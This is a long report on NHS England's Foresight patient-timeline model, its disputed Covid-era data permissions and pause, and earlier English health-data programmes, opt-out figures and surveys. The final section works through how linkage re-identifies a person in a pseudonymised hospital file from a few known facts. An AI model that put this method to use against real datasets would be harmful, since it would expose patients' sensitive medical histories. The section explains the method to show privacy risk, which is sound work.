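Foresight is a patient-timeline model trained on the records of about 57 million people in England. Some of those records came from family doctors, who had supplied them for research on Covid-19. The doctors' representatives say they did not know the records were being used to train a model. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, about a month after its announcement, and has not restarted it.

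### The model

Foresight started in two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, which provides mental health care. *Foresight* (2022) describes one model for each trust and a third for MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive-care records. Language software extracted the disorders, procedures, substances and findings from the records, and each model then learned to continue the sequence. The developers had all three models generate a medical history for the same starting point, a 43-year-old black woman. They hoped such simulations would eventually help answer "what if" questions about treatment. The team published the work in *The Lancet Digital Health*, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that took part.

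University College London and King's College London built the national version inside NHS England's secure data environment. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Richard Dobson, who co-leads the research, calls the model's data "broad but shallow" and would like to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans.

Sources differ on the size of the training data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dated from November 2018 to December 2023. The research team has also reported about 8 billion events, and medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives 55 million patients. The team may have counted at different stages of cleaning the data. These figures imply an average of roughly 140 to 180 events per person.

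Counts of the datasets involved differ. The team says it trained the model on eight. *CCU078*, the project's public record from Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), lists 29 that the project accessed. They include deaths, Covid-19 tests and vaccinations, hospital stays, maternity and mental health care, dispensed medicines, and national audits of heart disease and stroke. HDR UK is the charity that led the wider research programme. The campaign group medConfidential counts 49 linked datasets in NHS England's register entry for that programme, in its complaint to the Information Commissioner, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025).

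All three numbers could be right if the programme held 49 datasets, the project could open 29 and the model was trained on eight. The campaign group also alleges that every project in the programme could access all the data. It points out that the team's list of training data omits a special Covid-19 dataset on ethnicity, although NHS England advertised the model as representing the whole population. The omission is weak evidence of anything improper, because the team could have taken ethnicity from hospital or GP records. But if the allegation about access is true, an auditor couldn't tell from the agreement which records were used to train the model and would have to rely on the environment's logs.

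Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model, and that Meta gained no access to patient data. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the records, the model or its outputs.

### A permission written for the pandemic

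During the pandemic, NHS Digital collected coded GP records for Covid-19 planning and research. medConfidential describes the dataset as the whole coded GP history of every patient in England, except those with a Type 1 opt-out. Mrs Hall's diabetes code would be in it unless she had opted out at her practice.

The researchers reached these records through an agreement that was already in place. It covered CVD-COVID-UK, a programme on Covid-19 and heart disease run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of HDR UK. Baroness Merron, a health minister, explained the approvals to the House of Lords on 20 June 2025, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) reproduces. There were two levels:

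- **The agreement.** NHS Digital's independent advisers on data releases reviewed it eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. The Professional Advisory Group, which speaks for GPs, advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021.
- **Each project under it.** The programme's own Approvals and Oversight Board decided. A project needed the agreement of the board as a whole and of the NHS representative who sat on it. The programme then had to send the NHS a list of its projects every quarter.

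Neither the independent advisers nor the Advisory Group for Data that replaced them reviewed individual projects, according to a companion answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. The public record lists Foresight's start date as 3 December 2023 and its latest approval as 22 December 2023. By then, more than two years had passed since the GPs' group last advised on the agreement.

NHS England later defended the project by saying that the GPs' group had reviewed the agreement. The group had done so, but its last review came sixteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so it could hardly have considered whether "research" included training a generative model on every patient's history.

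medConfidential argues that this broke NHS England's own published process, which promises an additional review by the GPs' group for any application that includes GP data. NHS England could reply that the application was the umbrella agreement, which did get that review. The promise doesn't settle whether a new kind of use inside an old agreement needs a fresh look, though GPs reading it would probably have assumed so. It is harder to accept the campaign group's description of the projects as ones that HDR UK approved for itself, because on the minister's account the NHS representative could have stopped any of them.

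The National Data Opt-Out did not apply either. Work on the pandemic was exempt, which even medConfidential accepts was legitimate. The data therefore included people who had opted out nationally but not at their GP practice. If Foresight was not really a Covid-19 project, the exemption doesn't cover it. But NHS England might still not have applied the opt-out, because it treated pseudonymised extracts as anonymous when deciding whether the opt-out applied.

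### From the announcement to the pause

The universities and their funders announced Foresight on 7 May 2025, with quotes from two cabinet ministers in the press release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, the software engineer Junade Ali welcomed the project and stressed that the team had built the model for healthcare, unlike ChatGPT. The publicity used several terms for the data interchangeably. The British Heart Foundation described the data as de-identified in the headline of *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, and wrote below it that personal information "has been stripped away". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, praised the NHS's "secure and anonymised data".

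The Advisory Group for Data discussed the project on 15 May. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, NHS England confirmed at the meeting that the project was "novel". Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that the Joint GP IT Committee wrote to NHS England the same month to question whether Foresight was lawful. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, run the committee together.

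The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. By 4 June NHS England had agreed to the pause. It said its data protection officer would review the project and recommend any further action, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It defended the project by saying that approved researchers had worked under an agreement, inside an environment closed to outsiders, and that a member of NHS staff checks all results before they leave the environment.

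The doctors quoted at length in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* barely mention security. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes and respected patients' expectations. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, pointed out that GPs are the data controllers of their patients' records and wanted to be sure that nobody was using them "beyond its scope". A locked environment addresses the fear that somebody will steal the records, but not the concern of a GP who agreed to share them for one purpose and finds that the recipient has used them for another.

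According to medConfidential, the advisory group's minutes of 5 June record that NHS England suspended Foresight while it investigated. They also record that NHS England permanently ended the separate approval route for the whole programme, so every new project would go to the advisory group, as other applicants' projects do.

A week later, on 12 June, the group looked at the pending projects that the programme's board had already approved. medConfidential reports that the group did not support most of them. That suggests the board applied a looser standard than the NHS's own advisers, although an adviser may also withhold support because an application is incomplete. Eight projects later returned with more complete applications. The group advised that their published outputs "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes", and that the applications should be open about any model creation. Foresight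 was not among the eight because nobody had submitted it.

### The complaint and the regulator

medConfidential sent its complaint on 6 July 2025. By its own account, the Information Commissioner's Office was already looking into a complaint from the BMA. Much of the document is a campaigner's polemic, and it accuses HDR UK of deceiving both the public and NHS England, which the official answers don't establish. Two of its arguments deserve attention even so.

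NHS England's register marks many extracts as compliant with the regulator's anonymisation code. The campaign group medConfidential notes that this code dates from 2012 and interprets a law that Parliament has since replaced. The regulator's current guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data. medConfidential also points out that the file keeps the delivery dates of a woman with three children, which would almost certainly single her out, much as Mrs Hall's diagnoses could.

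NHS England relies on safeguards around the data as well as the removal of names, and these safeguards lower the risk that anyone will identify a patient. But under the regulator's guidance, a pseudonymised history kept in a controlled environment is still not anonymous for the body that controls it, so medConfidential seems to be right that "anonymised" was the wrong word.

The other argument is about who was responsible for the records. HDR UK applied for the data, but the register lists several universities as controllers and not HDR UK. medConfidential claimed that HDR UK actually made the decisions about the records, and so had a controller's duties to patients.

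The regulator's decision is known only at second hand. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry dated 26 September 2025 in its log of information requests, shows that somebody asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and that the ICO withheld part of it. The entry gives no outcome for the investigation. According to the campaign group medConfidential, the regulator found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint. The group also says that the regulator found a failure to follow NHS England's rules. Both could be true, since breaking an internal procedure isn't always a breach of data protection law.

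medConfidential now says that the researchers' own preprint contradicts the finding, because it tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK's data science centre first. This is thin evidence. An address for enquiries does not show who decides, and the NHS representative's veto supports the regulator. The veto doesn't show that NHS England decided alone, however, and data protection law does allow two bodies to be controllers jointly.

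If NHS England was the only controller, the question of purpose falls to it. According to the campaign group medConfidential, HDR UK insisted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, NHS England accepted this, and the regulator accepted NHS England's decision. If that is accurate, nobody independent has examined the purpose in detail. The group believes that the investigation report is not public. If so, outsiders cannot check the finding or the group's account of it.

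### Was it research on Covid-19?

The researchers have a reasonable case that the project was Covid-19 research. Its full title is "Foresight: a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". According to its public record, earlier pandemic models each predicted one narrow outcome, such as death after admission with Covid-19, and were of little use when a different prediction was needed. A general model could quickly make predictions for the next pandemic. The team's predictions before the pause were for direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19.

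medConfidential says that the publicity hardly mentioned the Covid-19 restriction until after the outcry. A report of the launch, Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, presents the pilot as a way to explore "earlier intervention and more personalised care", a much broader aim than pandemic research. NHS England's case study does list uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as something the team hopes to add, which implies that it did not think it had permission for them yet. But that version of the case study dates from July 2025, after the pause.

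The project's public record also promises a single model "for all diseases in all individuals". It suggests the model could help screen people for disease, identify those at risk of emergency admission, and simulate clinical trials. The record links the work to the government's ambition for "UK Sovereign foundation models", general-purpose models that the country would own. The public announcement mentioned predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses. A GP would not recognise these aims as pandemic research.

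Both descriptions fit because a patient-timeline model learns to predict every kind of event, whatever the team intends to study. A model that can forecast hospital stays for Covid-19 can also forecast them for cancer. Almost any illness after March 2020 could also count as an "indirect" outcome, because the pandemic delayed so much treatment.

The Covid-19 purpose therefore looks defensible for the tests that the team ran, but much weaker for the model as a lasting tool. A permission limited to Covid-19 can govern a general model only by restricting what people do with it afterwards. The agreement did this by keeping the model and its predictions inside the environment. The GPs' group never got to consider whether the agreement also allowed anyone to build a general model.

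### After the pause

In August 2026 the team posted a preprint on the national model, which it now calls Foresight-E. According to the passages medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full training data, generated predictions for people in a test set, and run first evaluations that produced aggregate scores. They had not yet asked NHS England to check any of these predictions for release. medConfidential says the preprint therefore contains no results from the environment, which would mean that nobody outside can judge the model's accuracy.

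The campaign group asks what the claims of May 2025 were based on if no results had left the environment. Most of those claims were about what the model *could* do, which a team can honestly say before it has results. But NHS England's case study said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and a project with no checked results can't have demonstrated them to the public.

medConfidential also reports that the preprint credits Cathie Sudlow, HDR UK's former chief scientist, with coordinating approvals and access to the data. Sudlow has argued publicly for keeping the kind of access that made Foresight possible. In evidence that UK Parliament published, Sudlow discussed a review, completed in November 2024, which concluded that Britain was slipping back from what it had achieved with health data during the pandemic. medConfidential quotes Sudlow as telling the committee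 that similar access could help with heart disease, cancer, diabetes and dementia, which harm people on a comparable scale. The group replies that these are permanent problems, and that patients and GPs accepted emergency rules because there was an emergency.

If the model is as useful as its makers hope, the pause delays its benefits. A commentary in Real World Data Science (2025) noted that a 2023 survey had already found more than 80 foundation models in healthcare, and that the NHS may one day find it cheaper to buy one than to train its own. A purchased model would have learned from other countries' patients. medConfidential doesn't oppose every such project and says this one could have been done safely through the normal process. It complains that HDR UK has never sent Foresight to the advisory group, despite having had a year to do so.

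The government has meanwhile changed the rules on the pandemic GP data, but the change doesn't clearly help Foresight. A draft direction called "GP Data for Consented Research" would let NHS England pass the records to studies outside Covid-19 if the patient has given explicit consent, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*. Doctors' representatives doubted that the consent condition would work in practice. medConfidential says that a direction authorising reuse took effect in 2026. If it kept the draft's consent condition, it would suit studies such as UK Biobank, whose volunteers signed a consent form, but the 57 million people whose records Foresight uses have not been asked to sign one.

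NHS England has described the project as paused since at least July 2025, and medConfidential, writing after the preprint appeared, says it is still paused. The group says HDR UK has applied to move its processing to a smaller secure environment in Wales. In 2025, medConfidential understood that the trained model was in a locked folder inside NHS England's environment, and that NHS England had refused every request to take it out. It also said the project had not assessed how to prove that the weights contain no patient's data, a question that experiments on similar models can partly answer. Because the weights have stayed in one place, NHS England could still delete them if it decided that the Covid-19 permission never covered them.

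## Other national programmes and how patients responded

The dispute over Foresight followed a decade of arguments in England about who may use NHS records. The health service has twice announced a national collection of GP records for planning and research, then backed down before it started. Court judgments, regulators' letters and official counts of objections from these episodes show how each permission failed. They do not show how often permissions fail, because programmes that run without controversy rarely end up in court or in the newspapers. England's experience also may not apply well to a country such as Denmark, whose registers have covered the whole population for many years.

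| Programme | What the state supplied | Permission | Recipient | Was a model trained? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data, 2013–2016 | Nothing; it planned to link GP and hospital records | No consent, but patients could object | The national data body | No | NHS England closed it |
| Royal Free hospital, 2015 | Identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients | A contract; the regulator rejected the claim of implied consent | DeepMind, owned by Google | No, on Google's evidence | Breach found, no fine, lawsuit dismissed |
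| GP data collection, 2021 | Nothing; it planned to collect coded GP records | No consent, but patients could object | NHS Digital, then approved researchers | No | Postponed, and still paused two years later |
| Federated Data Platform, from 2024 | Data for running services, some of it identifiable | A contract to process data on NHS instructions | A consortium led by Palantir | The contract gives suppliers no right to use data for their own purposes | In use; contract under review |
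| Health Data Research Service, from 2025 | Linked NHS data | Existing approvals | Approved academic and commercial researchers | Too early to tell | First projects funded |
| Single patient record | Nothing yet | A bill, then regulations | Clinicians and patients; researchers by existing routes | Not yet built | Before Parliament |

### care.data

NHS England designed care.data as a national file of linked records. According to Digital Health News, it would take data from GP practices first and other organisations later, and link them to hospital statistics inside the Health and Social Care Information Centre (later renamed NHS Digital). Patients would not be asked for consent, but they could register a type 1 objection with their GP practice or a new type 2 objection. The type 2 objection, which later became the National Data Opt-Out, let the Centre receive a patient's record but stopped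 it from passing on anything that identified the patient.

NHS England halted the scheme on 18 February 2014, days before its planned start, Pulse reported. In *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing*, Kelsey (2014), NHS England's director for patients and information, wrote that patients needed more time to learn about sharing and their right to object. Kelsey treated the problem as a lack of publicity, but the right to object was itself defective.

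Patients began registering type 2 objections when the scheme launched in February 2014. The Centre couldn't extract the codes from GP systems without a direction from the health secretary, which took two years to arrive. The objections came into force on 29 April 2016, and until then they didn't restrict what the Centre shared. The Centre had guessed that about 700,000 people had objected, but the real number was much higher. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) put it at 2.2% of patients.

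Ministers told Parliament in July 2016 that NHS England had decided to close care.data after two independent reviews of data security and consent (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The government said it still wanted the benefits of data sharing and that the work would continue under another board.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

England's best-documented transfer of patient records to an AI company was decided by one hospital trust, the Royal Free in London. Most of what is known about it comes from the High Court's judgment in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023).

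In September 2015 the Royal Free and Google signed an information sharing agreement. The immediate aim was an app, later called Streams, to warn doctors when a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing, but the purpose clause also covered real-time detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The hospital remained the data controller, and DeepMind had to return or destroy the identifiable data when the project ended in 2017.

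The next month the hospital switched a live data feed to DeepMind that had gone to University College London for an earlier kidney project. It also sent up to four years of past records. A message in the feed could include a patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, with test results and sometimes a clinician's notes. The hospital's laboratory tested samples for local GPs, and the transfer included those results. If Mrs Hall had lived in north London, her blood test could have reached DeepMind without her ever visiting the hospital.

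Both sides in the later lawsuit agreed that nobody had asked the patients, told them or given them a chance to opt out.

The company says it trained no model on the records. Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams, gave evidence that the team built and first tested the app on invented patients. Clinicians then compared the app's alerts with their own judgement, using the real records of roughly 200 to 300 people. The alerts came from an NHS decision tree, which uses fixed rules, not AI, to look for changes in a blood marker called creatinine.

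In October 2015, however, DeepMind applied to an NHS ethics committee for approval of a project that would use machine learning to improve the prediction of kidney injury, and the committee approved it two weeks later. The company says that the approval belonged to a wider project it never pursued, and that any patient data would have been anonymised or pseudonymised first. The patients' lawyers couldn't contradict this, and the judge did not have to resolve it. So the statement that nobody trained a model rests on the company's own evidence, which no trial has tested. The agreement's purpose clause would have done little to stop DeepMind from training one.

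ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), announced on 3 July, found that the hospital had failed to comply with data protection law, in part because it had not adequately told patients that their records would be used in the test. The hospital had argued that the testing counted as direct care, for which patients' consent is implied. The regulator disagreed because, as Inside Privacy summarises its reasoning, someone who had come to the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a third party to have access to their records to test a new app. The regulator also found that the hospital had not shown that it needed to supply 1.6 million records.

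Google thinks the regulator misunderstood the test, since clinicians looked at only a few hundred records. That defence partly helps the regulator's case, because if the test needed 300 patients, DeepMind needed another reason to hold the records of the other 1.6 million. An app in use on the wards would need those records, since an alert that looks for changes over time needs past results and a hospital can't know in advance who will be admitted. But Streams did not go live until February 2017, sixteen months after the transfer.

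The ICO did not fine the hospital, and Streams could continue to use the data, according to Allen & Overy's *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a law firm's commentary. The hospital signed an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital had not breached patients' confidentiality. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health and care data in England, wrote to the ICO to disagree. DeepMind admitted that it had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about its accountability to patients and the public.

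Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. English law allows one person to sue for a whole group only if everyone in it has the same interest. This group included people with long and sensitive hospital histories and people with one blood test. To get around this, Prismall's lawyers asked only for the damages that even the least affected member would deserve. The High Court threw out the case in 2023 because there was no realistic prospect of showing that every one of the 1.6 million had a claim, according to Claims Journal (2024). The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024 (*Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*, 2024).

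Neither ruling means that the transfer was lawful, but they leave patients in England with no easy way to get compensation for a mass transfer. The harm to each person may be too small or too varied for a joint claim, and too small to be worth suing over alone. The 57 million people in Foresight's training data would face the same obstacle.

Deletion was the hospital's one effective remedy. By Hughes's account, the hospital twice told DeepMind to delete older records, and DeepMind did so. The hospital had stopped using the app by January 2023. If DeepMind had trained a model on the records, deleting them would not have settled what to do about the model's weights.

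### The 2021 collection of GP records

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to gather the coded GP records of patients in England into one pseudonymised database. It revived the idea behind care.data, without the pandemic limits that applied to the GP data NHS Digital was already collecting. Patients had until 23 June to object, and campaigners urged them to do so. Doctors and privacy groups complained that hardly anybody knew about the plan.

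Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used official figures to count the opt-outs that followed. Between the end of May and the end of June, 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out, almost as many as in the previous seven years. This raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. Among people in their forties, the rate more than doubled, from 2.89% to 6.04%. Women opted out more than men (5.53% against 4.41%). Local rates at the end of June ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, and the researchers found no clear link with how deprived an area was.

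Many of these people probably used the wrong form, since only a type 1 objection would have kept their GP records out of the new database. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that NHS England clearly signposted only the national opt-out, and that type 1 objections therefore rose by only about a quarter while national opt-outs doubled. The figure of a quarter is rough because the 2016 count may include some patients twice, and the rise can't be dated to 2021 because the counts are from 2016 and 2025. Still, there were 2.0 million type 1 objections and 3.46 million national opt-outs in 2025, so at least 1.4 million people had registered only the national opt-out.

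The government first moved the start to September. On 19 July it dropped the fixed date, and NHS Digital's *New plans to increase protection and strengthen security for GP data collection* (2021) set three conditions for going ahead:

- Patients must be able to opt out or back in at any time, and NHS Digital must delete their data even if it has already been uploaded.
- Approved researchers must work on de-identified data inside a secure environment that the data does not leave.
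- A publicity campaign must have made more people aware of the programme and their choices.

The National Data Guardian listed a fourth, that the NHS must first clear its backlog of opt-outs.

The promise to delete data went further than the National Data Opt-Out, which does not apply to data already released. It would also have been hard to keep for a trained model, a case the conditions did not mention. In the same notice, NHS Digital reassured the public by pointing to an environment already in operation, the one CVD-COVID-UK and later Foresight used. So the safeguard ministers offered in 2021 was in place when GPs complained in 2025, and it had kept the data from leaving the environment, as designed.

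In July 2023, Understanding Patient Data (2021), an organisation that promotes public discussion of health data, added a note to its coverage saying that the roll-out was still paused.

The pandemic collection is a useful comparison because it took much the same records from much the same people. medConfidential, which often criticises the NHS, says that the collection ran for years without controversy and that national opt-outs fell between March 2019 and June 2020. People seem to have objected in 2021 to the open-ended purpose more than to the collection itself. But people are more forgiving in an emergency, and the pandemic collection had no opt-out deadline for campaigners to publicise.

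### The Federated Data Platform

The next large programme, the Federated Data Platform, was for running the health service rather than for research. The software connects the separate systems in which NHS organisations keep their data, so that a hospital can, for example, match patients on its waiting list to free operating theatres. Each hospital trust controls its own version and NHS England runs a national one, according to Powell (2026) in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs. A consortium led by Palantir, an American data-analytics company, won the contract in November 2023. Horton (2026), in *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*, values the contract at £330 million.

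Some data pass through a staging area called the National Data Integration Tenant before they reach the national version. NHS England organises the files and removes identifiers there, so the staging area holds identifiable records. NHS England had published an impact assessment setting out who could see personal data and why. According to it, only NHS England staff could see identifiable records in the staging area.

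In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported from internal briefings that NHS England had agreed to create an administrative role that would give outside contractors access. On 15 May NHS England told one of its advisory groups about an error in the assessment, according to minutes in its *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*. On 3 June the National Data Guardian, who had reviewed the assessment with the ICO, said her office had not known about the contractors.

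NHS England admitted the mistake later that month and apologised. Its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* states that three Palantir engineers had administrator access for technical support. A further 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access to particular datasets as of 15 June. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament put the second group at 22, including 19 employed by Palantir or its partners; access is temporary, so the number changes. NHS England says that the engineers do not routinely look at patient data, that it audits their activity monthly, and that suppliers may not use the data for their own purposes. The last condition would stop Palantir from training its own model on the records.

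The health innovation minister told MPs that she was "very sorry" and described the problem as a paperwork error that didn't affect the access controls, according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). The evidence doesn't establish that anyone hid anything, despite the headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*. NHS England says its website had always stated that suppliers would have some access. But if the administrator role was new that spring, as the *Financial Times* report implies, the problem may have been that nobody updated the documents to reflect the decision.

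Either way, two bodies responsible for checking the programme had checked an incorrect description. An auditor trying to reconstruct who had handled a training dataset would start from this kind of document. The National Data Guardian (2026), which gives advice and has no power to investigate, accepted the correction in its July update but said that it could not independently verify that the contractors' access was necessary.

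In June the Guardian told the public that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform because the NHS was using it solely to support patients' care. The July update also removed this passage, as outside the scope of the statement and possibly confusing. The claim had been hard to reconcile with the platform's published uses. Powell's briefing lists national planning and the analysis of population needs among them, and planning is one of the purposes the opt-out is meant to cover. NHS England might answer that the data used for planning are pseudonymised, the same reasoning that kept the opt-out from applying to many research extracts. People who have opted out now have less official guidance on whether their choice affects how the platform uses their data.

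Too many people wrote to the Guardian through the Not With My NHS Data campaign for each to get an individual reply. Two parliamentary committees have recommended that the government end the contract when its first term runs out in March 2027. NHS England must tell the suppliers by December 2026 if it will not extend the contract.

### The research service and the single patient record

Two newer schemes will determine how developers get English health data in future. One is the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to be a single point of access to national datasets. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, are funding it with up to £600 million. It will serve approved researchers in companies and universities, according to the UK government. Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, also said that it should benefit "the Treasury coffers", according to Digital Health News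 (*UK should make money from NHS patient data, says health minister*).

In December 2026 the service announced £7.2 million for eleven projects, described in HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). One links 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records to find out who is most at risk of heart disease. Another compares children's treatment across fourteen hospitals. Researchers will analyse the data in secure environments, so training a model on the heart scans would raise the same unsettled question of whether they may take the weights out.

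According to Understanding Patient Data, the government also plans to reform the 2002 regulations that let researchers use confidential records without consent, and wants national and regional bodies to be deciding on access to all data, including GP records, by the end of 2027. Understanding Patient Data's *Live and forthcoming policy debates* notes that the government is reviewing the national opt-out too.

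The single patient record is intended for care. A doctor in any hospital would see the same full history, and from 2028 patients would see theirs in the NHS App. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), the bill creates no new legal route for research or planning. The record can supply data for those purposes only where a separate legal basis already exists.

This limit is real but narrower than it sounds. The bill leaves the existing routes unchanged, but they were written when they gave researchers access to scattered files, and they would now give access to a complete, linked history of everyone in England. The government also intends to rewrite the main route. The fact sheet says that data from the record will be available for research and planning, and lists the development of treatments for cancer and diabetes as a benefit.

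The bill also weakens the position of GPs, who until now could refuse to supply data. *What's in the new Health Bill?*, from the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, notes that the health secretary could compel every part of the NHS, including GPs, to supply it. According to *The Single Patient Record*, an analysis by the law firm Hill Dickinson, later regulations would set out the details, and could fine those who fail to comply and set aside the usual duty of confidentiality. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations after a consultation. Iceland's Supreme Court faulted its parliament for similarly leaving safeguards to later instruments, although regulations approved by both Houses are a stronger check than a company's licence. Understanding Patient Data expects debate over the bill to include arguments about AI and commercial access, even though the bill does not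 deal with them.

### How many people objected

Official counts of national objections cover all these episodes except the start of care.data, because the objection did not exist before it.

| Date | National objections | Context |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1,228,832 (2.2%) | care.data about to close |
| July 2018 | 1,602,910 | A year after the Royal Free finding |
| End of May 2021 | 1,683,420 (2.77%) | GP collection just announced |
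| End of June 2021 | 3,023,282 (4.97%) | First deadline to object had passed |
| November 2021 | 5.39% | Collection postponed |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million (5.6%) | Two months before Foresight's announcement |
| October 2025 | Unchanged | Four months after Foresight's pause |
| End of May 2026 | 5.62% | Reports of contractors' access to the platform |

Only the 2021 collection was followed by an obvious surge in opt-outs. Foresight used the records of nearly everyone in England, but the number of opt-outs stayed level. Few patients may have heard about it, or few may have minded. Or the difference may be that the 2021 plan gave people a deadline and a form, whereas Foresight's data had already been used for training, so an objection would have changed nothing. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they end too early to measure the reaction to NHS England's apology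 in June 2026.

People who opted out in 2021 have mostly not opted back in, even though the government postponed the data collection that alarmed them. A badly handled announcement can therefore reduce the number of patients in every later dataset to which the opt-out applies.

A registered objection isn't always the patient's considered decision. According to medConfidential, fewer than ten GP practices account for a tenth of all type 1 objections in England, apparently because of how they register new patients. Some of those patients may not know that they have objected.

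### What people say in surveys

Understanding Patient Data runs a regular survey that includes direct questions about AI. *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports the third round, from May 2026, with a nationally representative UK sample of 1,279 people aged 16 and over. With a sample of that size, the results could be off by about three percentage points either way. The published summary groups the answers by topic and does not give the exact wording of the questions.

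Support was lowest for using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, at 35%, compared with 43% for planning services and 45% for research. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and other research bodies, compared with 42% for partnerships with drug companies and 35% for those with technology companies. Some people will have been neutral or unsure, so 35% support does not mean that 65% are opposed. A technology company that develops patient-timeline models combines the least-supported use with the least-supported type of partner. Foresight was built by universities, so its type of partner would presumably have had more support.

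In the survey, 89% of people were comfortable with the use of their own data, but 49% said it depended on the situation. Confidence in data security had fallen from 58% to 52% in less than a year.

The same survey shows that people's stated views are a poor guide to what they have done. About 345 respondents (27%) thought they had opted out, while the 5.62% rate on the register for England would predict about 70. The survey covers the whole UK and the register only England, but that can't explain so large a gap. Men were more likely than women to say they had opted out, but the register shows the reverse. Some people may have confused the opt-out with a cookie notice, a setting in the NHS App, or another form they once ticked. About a fifth of adults seem to think they have opted out when they have not.

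medConfidential adds that when pollsters describe the current rules neutrally, the share who say they would opt out comes close to half, up from around 40% in 2014. The group is campaigning for stronger opt-outs and the wording of such polls has varied, so the trend is less reliable than the general level. But 36% of people in the Understanding Patient Data survey did not know that they could opt out at all, and another 21% were unsure. A low registered rate is therefore weak evidence of consent.

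Stated intentions can also overstate how many people will opt out. A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir, and 41% of these said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, against 29% who said it did not. If even a small share of them had then opted out, the number on the register would have jumped, but by the end of May it had not. They may not have got round to it, since the fieldwork ended on 18 May, less than two weeks before the date of the register figure.

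The government's main evidence on the single patient record is a public deliberation, in which people discuss an issue at length before giving a view. Independent facilitators ran it for NHS England and the health department in late 2024 and early 2025, with 2,000 people across England. A majority favoured the record and called for strong security and transparency. Deliberation lets people learn about a subject that most know little about, but the organisers choose what participants hear. medConfidential dismisses parts of the department's public engagement in that period as "little more than push polls", meaning surveys designed to steer people to an answer. The government's summary quotes one participant who was keen on research uses, which doesn't show how many others agreed.

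Participants were also judging a record for doctors to use. A patient may want the hospital to know about her allergies without agreeing to let a company train a model on her medical history. Neither the deliberation's published results nor the survey's categories distinguish a model that stays inside an NHS environment from one that a company takes away.

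## Tests that re-identified people in released health data

Governments usually replace patients' names with codes before supplying health records. The codes hide a patient only from people who know little else about her. Since the 1990s, researchers and journalists have tested how much an outsider has to know to identify one person's record, and a few ordinary facts have often been enough.

### How linkage works

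Researchers call the method *linkage*. The attacker starts with facts about a named person, perhaps from a news story or a conversation at work, and looks for records that fit them all. If only one record fits, it probably belongs to that person. The attacker doesn't need to break the code that replaced the name. The same code marks every entry about a patient, so finding one entry reveals the rest.

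Suppose Mrs Hall has an operation that surgeons perform 100,000 times a year across the country. A colleague knows the day she had it, her sex, and the month and year of her birth. The colleague also has a copy of a pseudonymised hospital file that covers everybody.

About 274 patients have the operation on a given day (100,000 ÷ 365). Twelve birth months, 85 birth years and two sexes make 2,040 combinations. If the patients fall evenly across these combinations, each of the other 273 has a 1 in 2,040 chance of sharing Mrs Hall's combination. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/2,040)<sup>273</sup>, or about 87%.

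About 87 times in 100, the colleague finds only the woman's record. Most other searches turn up two candidates, and a guess between them is right half the time, which brings the overall success rate to about 94%. The colleague can then read about her diabetes and any miscarriage, overdose or psychiatric admission in the file.

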